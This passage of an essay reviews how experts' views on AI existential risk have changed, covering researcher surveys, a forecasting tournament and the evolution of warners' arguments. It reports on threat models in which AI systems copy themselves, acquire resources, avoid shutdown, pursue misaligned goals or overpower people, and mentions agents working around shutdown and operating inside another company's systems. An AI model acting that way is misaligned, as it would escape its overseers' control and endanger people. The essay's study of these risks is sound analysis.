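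| Emily Bender | 2020–2021: form without meaning, and present harms | September 2026: industry insiders get too much credence | No | No |

Four of the eight critics moved to the warners' side, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of the share of all critics who did. Even in a random sample of eight critics from 2015, four switching would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 84%. These eight were not chosen at random, and a different choice of names could have given almost any share. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are in the table because they changed their minds, and Bender is there because her argument didn't depend on what AI could do.

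Fame also limits which cases there are to choose from. A Nobel laureate who renounces his life's work makes international news, but a little-known professor who reread the arguments in 2023 and decided that she had been right the first time does not, and neither does one who quietly became worried. People who argue in public for a living may also behave differently from other critics, since they have more to lose by retracting a claim and more chances to explain themselves. Hanania acknowledged a similar problem in 2023. His views had shifted a good deal after he talked to two critics of the warnings, and he noted that he just happened to know both of them already.

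The eight aren't independent of one another either. They have read, taught and argued with each other, so their views provide less information than those of eight strangers would. Marcus was Pinker's doctoral student. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and alongside Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s. Bengio was changing his own view when Hinton announced his change in 2023, and the two had been talking for decades.

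A better sample is the set of short essays that Edge published in January 2015, in which nearly 200 scientists, writers and others, including Pinker, answered the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Someone could sort the essays by which step of the argument for AI risk each writer denied, before looking at anything the writer said later, and then find each writer's latest statement on the subject. Most have probably said nothing since, which would also be worth knowing.

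## Whether expert groups and the warners moved too

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, whatever they think of the danger, so its surveys avoid choosing people for their fame. The respondents differ each time, so the surveys can show a change in the field's views but not whether any one researcher changed their mind.

### The odds that researchers give

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better than people, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Since 2022 it has also asked directly how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The table uses the direct question for every year except 2016. Respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced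 AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| When the researchers answered | Respondents | Median probability of catastrophe | Wanted a higher priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date for human-level machines moved more than a decade earlier, but their median risk estimate did not change. By December 2024, the date had moved another five years earlier and the median risk estimate had doubled.

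Researchers probably became slightly more worried, but the doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents said 10% or more in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% for three wordings combined, according to Portfolio. The mean answer to the direct question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

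The median could have stayed flat even if researchers took AI's progress into account. The answer to the direct question is roughly the chance that human-level machines ever arrive multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Because the question sets no deadline, a researcher who already thought the machines would come eventually has no reason to raise the first number when the expected date moves from 2059 to 2047. The second might go up, because people have less time to prepare, or down, because chatbots turned out to follow instructions better than the machines in the old stories. Only researchers who, like Hinton, had been calm because they thought the machines were far away needed to revise their answer.

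A less flattering explanation is that people answer the two questions separately and never check one against the other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four wordings of the risk question. In 2023, three had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth, which asked about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%. Such a catastrophe is only one of the kinds that the direct question covers, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different respondents saw each version, but the gap between wordings in 2023 was as large as the whole rise in the median a year later.

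The demand for safety research grew most between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date and the median risk estimate didn't move much. So researchers can change their minds about step five of the warners' argument, what to do, without changing the numbers they give for the rest. A higher risk estimate doesn't bring agreement on policy either. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes.

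The answers also varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about three quarters gave at least 1%, which is high for an outcome like extinction. But he is right that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. Language models don't supply an independent opinion either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the direct question and warns that their answers probably echo their training data, including the published surveys.

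Researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey in December 2024, so it doesn't show how they reacted to the events of 2026. There is little later evidence. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 30.4% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 7.8% found it not plausible at all, though nearly half expected AI's long-run effect to be good. The poll has no earlier round for comparison.

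People inside the companies give higher estimates of extinction risk in filmed interviews. Palisade Research interviewed 22 current and former AI lab staff and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that most of those who agreed to take part had something to say.

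Stanford's standing panel on AI has also changed its tone. Its 2016 report found no imminent threat to humankind, but its 2026 report concludes that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The panel's members had also changed, and these risks do not necessarily include extinction.

### Eleven worried people and eleven calm ones

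The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to tracking how particular people change their minds. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on threats to human survival, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). The participants tried to persuade one another and mostly failed. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

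The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute wanted people who disagreed, so the two groups' medians don't represent experts in general.

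The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, reading each other's arguments and talking with a moderator. Their median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Each group moved towards the other by a fifth of its own starting figure, and they finished about 20 percentage points apart. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025, *Risk Analysis*), has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

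The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by then that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

An invented example shows why even a good question does so little to narrow the gap. Suppose the concerned group gives "yes" a 50% chance and would move its risk estimate to 24% after a "yes" and 16% after a "no". Suppose the sceptics give "yes" a 20% chance and would move to 0.5% or 0.025%. Weighted by these chances, the possible estimates average out to each group's present one, 20% and 0.12%, because people who expect to become more worried should already be more worried. The gap would shrink from 19.9 points to 16 after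 a "no" but grow to 23.5 after a "yes", because the concerned group would move up further than the sceptics. An observer who gives "yes" a 35% chance, halfway between the groups, would expect the gap to shrink by about 1.3 points.

More importantly, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing by that figure gives each group's chance of catastrophe if such machines exist, which was about 22% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. Proof that human-level AI was certain would therefore have raised the sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The groups disagreed almost entirely about steps three and four, what the machines would try to do and whether people could stop them.

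The two groups were closer on a broader set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics differed mainly on speed and finality, as they expected bad outcomes to come slowly and leave time to respond. The institute concluded that long-term expectations explained the split better than forecasts for the next few years, and that broader differences in worldview probably played a part.

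A later check of the 2022 tournament supports this. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose dates had passed. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Yet participants who had forecast the near term well were about as worried about extinction as those who had forecast it badly.

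Superforecasters' poor record of forecasting AI capabilities doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, but it should make them somewhat less credible, since they were calm partly because they expected plenty of time. They are no longer calm about lesser disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%.

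New test scores mostly won't persuade critics who already expect powerful machines, though warners sometimes talk as if each one should. Evidence of an agent resisting its operators, or of a long run of capable agents that don't, bears more directly on the disputed steps. The institute's question about self-copying systems was a start.

### How the warners' own argument changed

Warners have also replaced some of their reasons while keeping their conclusion. Tom Adamczewski documented this while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found three features in the case that *Superintelligence* made:

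1. The danger comes from machines whose goals don't match what people want.
2. Machine abilities will jump suddenly instead of growing gradually.
3. An existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, the second feature supports much of the rest. If one system leaps ahead of the others, it can gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. People can't learn from smaller failures, because no slightly weaker systems exist to fail first. And a machine can go straight from too weak to rebel to too strong to stop. If progress is gradual, rival systems have similar strength, mistakes show up early, and the critics' argument that people will have many chances to step in becomes much stronger.

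By 2019 some leading warners had dropped the idea that AI abilities would jump suddenly. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that AI would have a "slow takeoff", meaning that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that would be fast by current standards, since world output now takes about two decades to double. In 2019 he described one way AI could go wrong. People train systems to improve what they can measure, such as reported crime or sales, and the systems get so good at it that the measures no longer reflect what people care about. Companies and governments depend on the systems too much to turn them off, and people gradually lose their say over the future without any single act of rebellion.

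Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued along similar lines. Others described dangers that don't require machines with the wrong goals, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought most of the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that the dangers in them were rarely existential. One reader of his essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, added that worries about arms races still depend on the assumption of sudden growth, because otherwise being first would matter less.

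The shift from the sudden-jump argument to the gradual one looks less like a moving target when the warners are considered individually. Christiano publicly disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rather than relying on the jump and then quietly giving it up. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while Yudkowsky thought catastrophe almost certain. Adamczewski's complaint that outsiders couldn't tell which argument had persuaded which people is harder to answer. Someone who joined the cause because of the sudden jump, and stayed for the gradual version, may never have asked whether the gradual version alone would have persuaded them.

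Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the joke paper on super-sized machines, questioned the case for AI risk from the inside in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted that AI would arrive as a "brain in a box", one very capable system in a world otherwise much like ours. He also doubted that engineers would first make a machine clever and then have to give it a goal. In machine learning, a system acquires its abilities and its aims in the same training, so a cleaning robot that hasn't learned to avoid hurting the cat isn't yet a good cleaning robot. He still thought the subject deserved more work than it was getting. His response fits the definition of updating well, because he publicly criticised the arguments and held their conclusion less firmly.

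The change over goals was less open. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written at length about how hard it would be to specify human values precisely enough for a machine. GPT-4 then answered questions about what people want rather sensibly. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should count as good news for anyone who had thought specifying values was hard, and that the warners had not said so. Yudkowsky and his colleagues denied any change. They replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them.

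The record partly supports them. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that a machine might well understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue its literal goal. But the earlier writing also treated expressing a value in words or code as a severe obstacle, and systems that people can ask have made that easier. Warners who considered this one of the main difficulties should have lowered their estimate of the risk somewhat, even if the problem of giving a machine the right motives remained.

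The argument about a sudden jump in AI capabilities has returned in a changed form. *Artificial Intelligence*, an academic review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, still treats power-seeking and rapid progress after human-level AI as the two influential arguments. In September 2026 Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). By November he spoke of a reasonable chance of mass death or the overthrow of the government within six months (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra expected that systems produced by a feedback loop in AI research could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

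These are open changes of view that follow new evidence, chiefly METR's report on Anthropic, though redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of it. The witnesses also aren't independent of one another. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones adds that even most people who fear extinction from AI expect such dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

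### "Nearly without exception, wrong"

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, says the warners' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong", in a passage that Marcus quotes with approval. Mock complains that warners treat people in power as sensible players of a game. He argues that the warners prepared for machines that disobey and had no answer when a defence secretary wanted the machines for himself.

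The oldest forecasts support Mock. Around 2000 Yudkowsky expected transhuman AI by about 2010, and he co-founded his institute to build it as fast as possible. When he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he thought a small team might build an AI that improved itself to superhuman level with a few key ideas and modest computing power. Instead, progress has come from huge companies with vast amounts of data and billions of dollars' worth of chips, and several of them have kept pace with one another. After AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017, however, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the 2008 debate, which was a fair point about speed but not about small teams.

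The warners reply to Mock that their recent forecasts were more accurate than everyone else's. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over eighteen months, and that most events the heads of AI companies had predicted within six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027* predicted progress about a third too fast, a much smaller error than the superforecasters made. Warners had also described machines that exploit badly chosen goals and work around shutdown long before anyone saw a model do these things.

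This answer is good on capability but only partial on behaviour. It doesn't address Mock's point about politics. Some of the language used by warners who wanted restraint did help the case for a race. As with the superforecasters, a record on capability also doesn't settle who is right about extinction.

In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, which counts against that claim. But his actual forecast was that nobody would solve *all* the weaknesses on his list, from bad chess to false statements, within 24 to 36 months, and it does not expire until the middle of 2028.

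### Which changes the warners announced

Warners have been fairly good at announcing changes to their predicted dates and plans. In 2008, Yudkowsky published essays about how foolish he had been to want to build superintelligence quickly. His institute admitted that its main research programme had largely failed, and in early 2024 it announced a move to campaigning because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Daniel Kokotajlo has published revisions in both directions, which most critics have never done. He pushed his dates back in 2025, when progress was slower than forecast in *AI 2027*, and brought them forward in 2026.

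The warners have been worse at saying when one of their reasons for concern has lost force. Few have written that the danger looks smaller because abilities grew gradually or because models understand instructions. Those who do tend to leave the group, so a survey of warners would miss them, just as critics who grow worried stop counting as critics. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, who had both worked on making AI safe, argued in late 2023 that AI would be easy to control and put the chance of a takeover at about 1%.

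Yudkowsky has remained certain even though his case no longer includes the small team, the early date or the research programme. He can say that none of these was essential, and he may be right, but LeCun could say the same about his table example. Christiano has at least given a date for the disaster he fears. If May 2027 passes without a disaster on that scale, that will not refute his "reasonable chance", and because he gave no number, readers will have to see whether he lowers his estimate.
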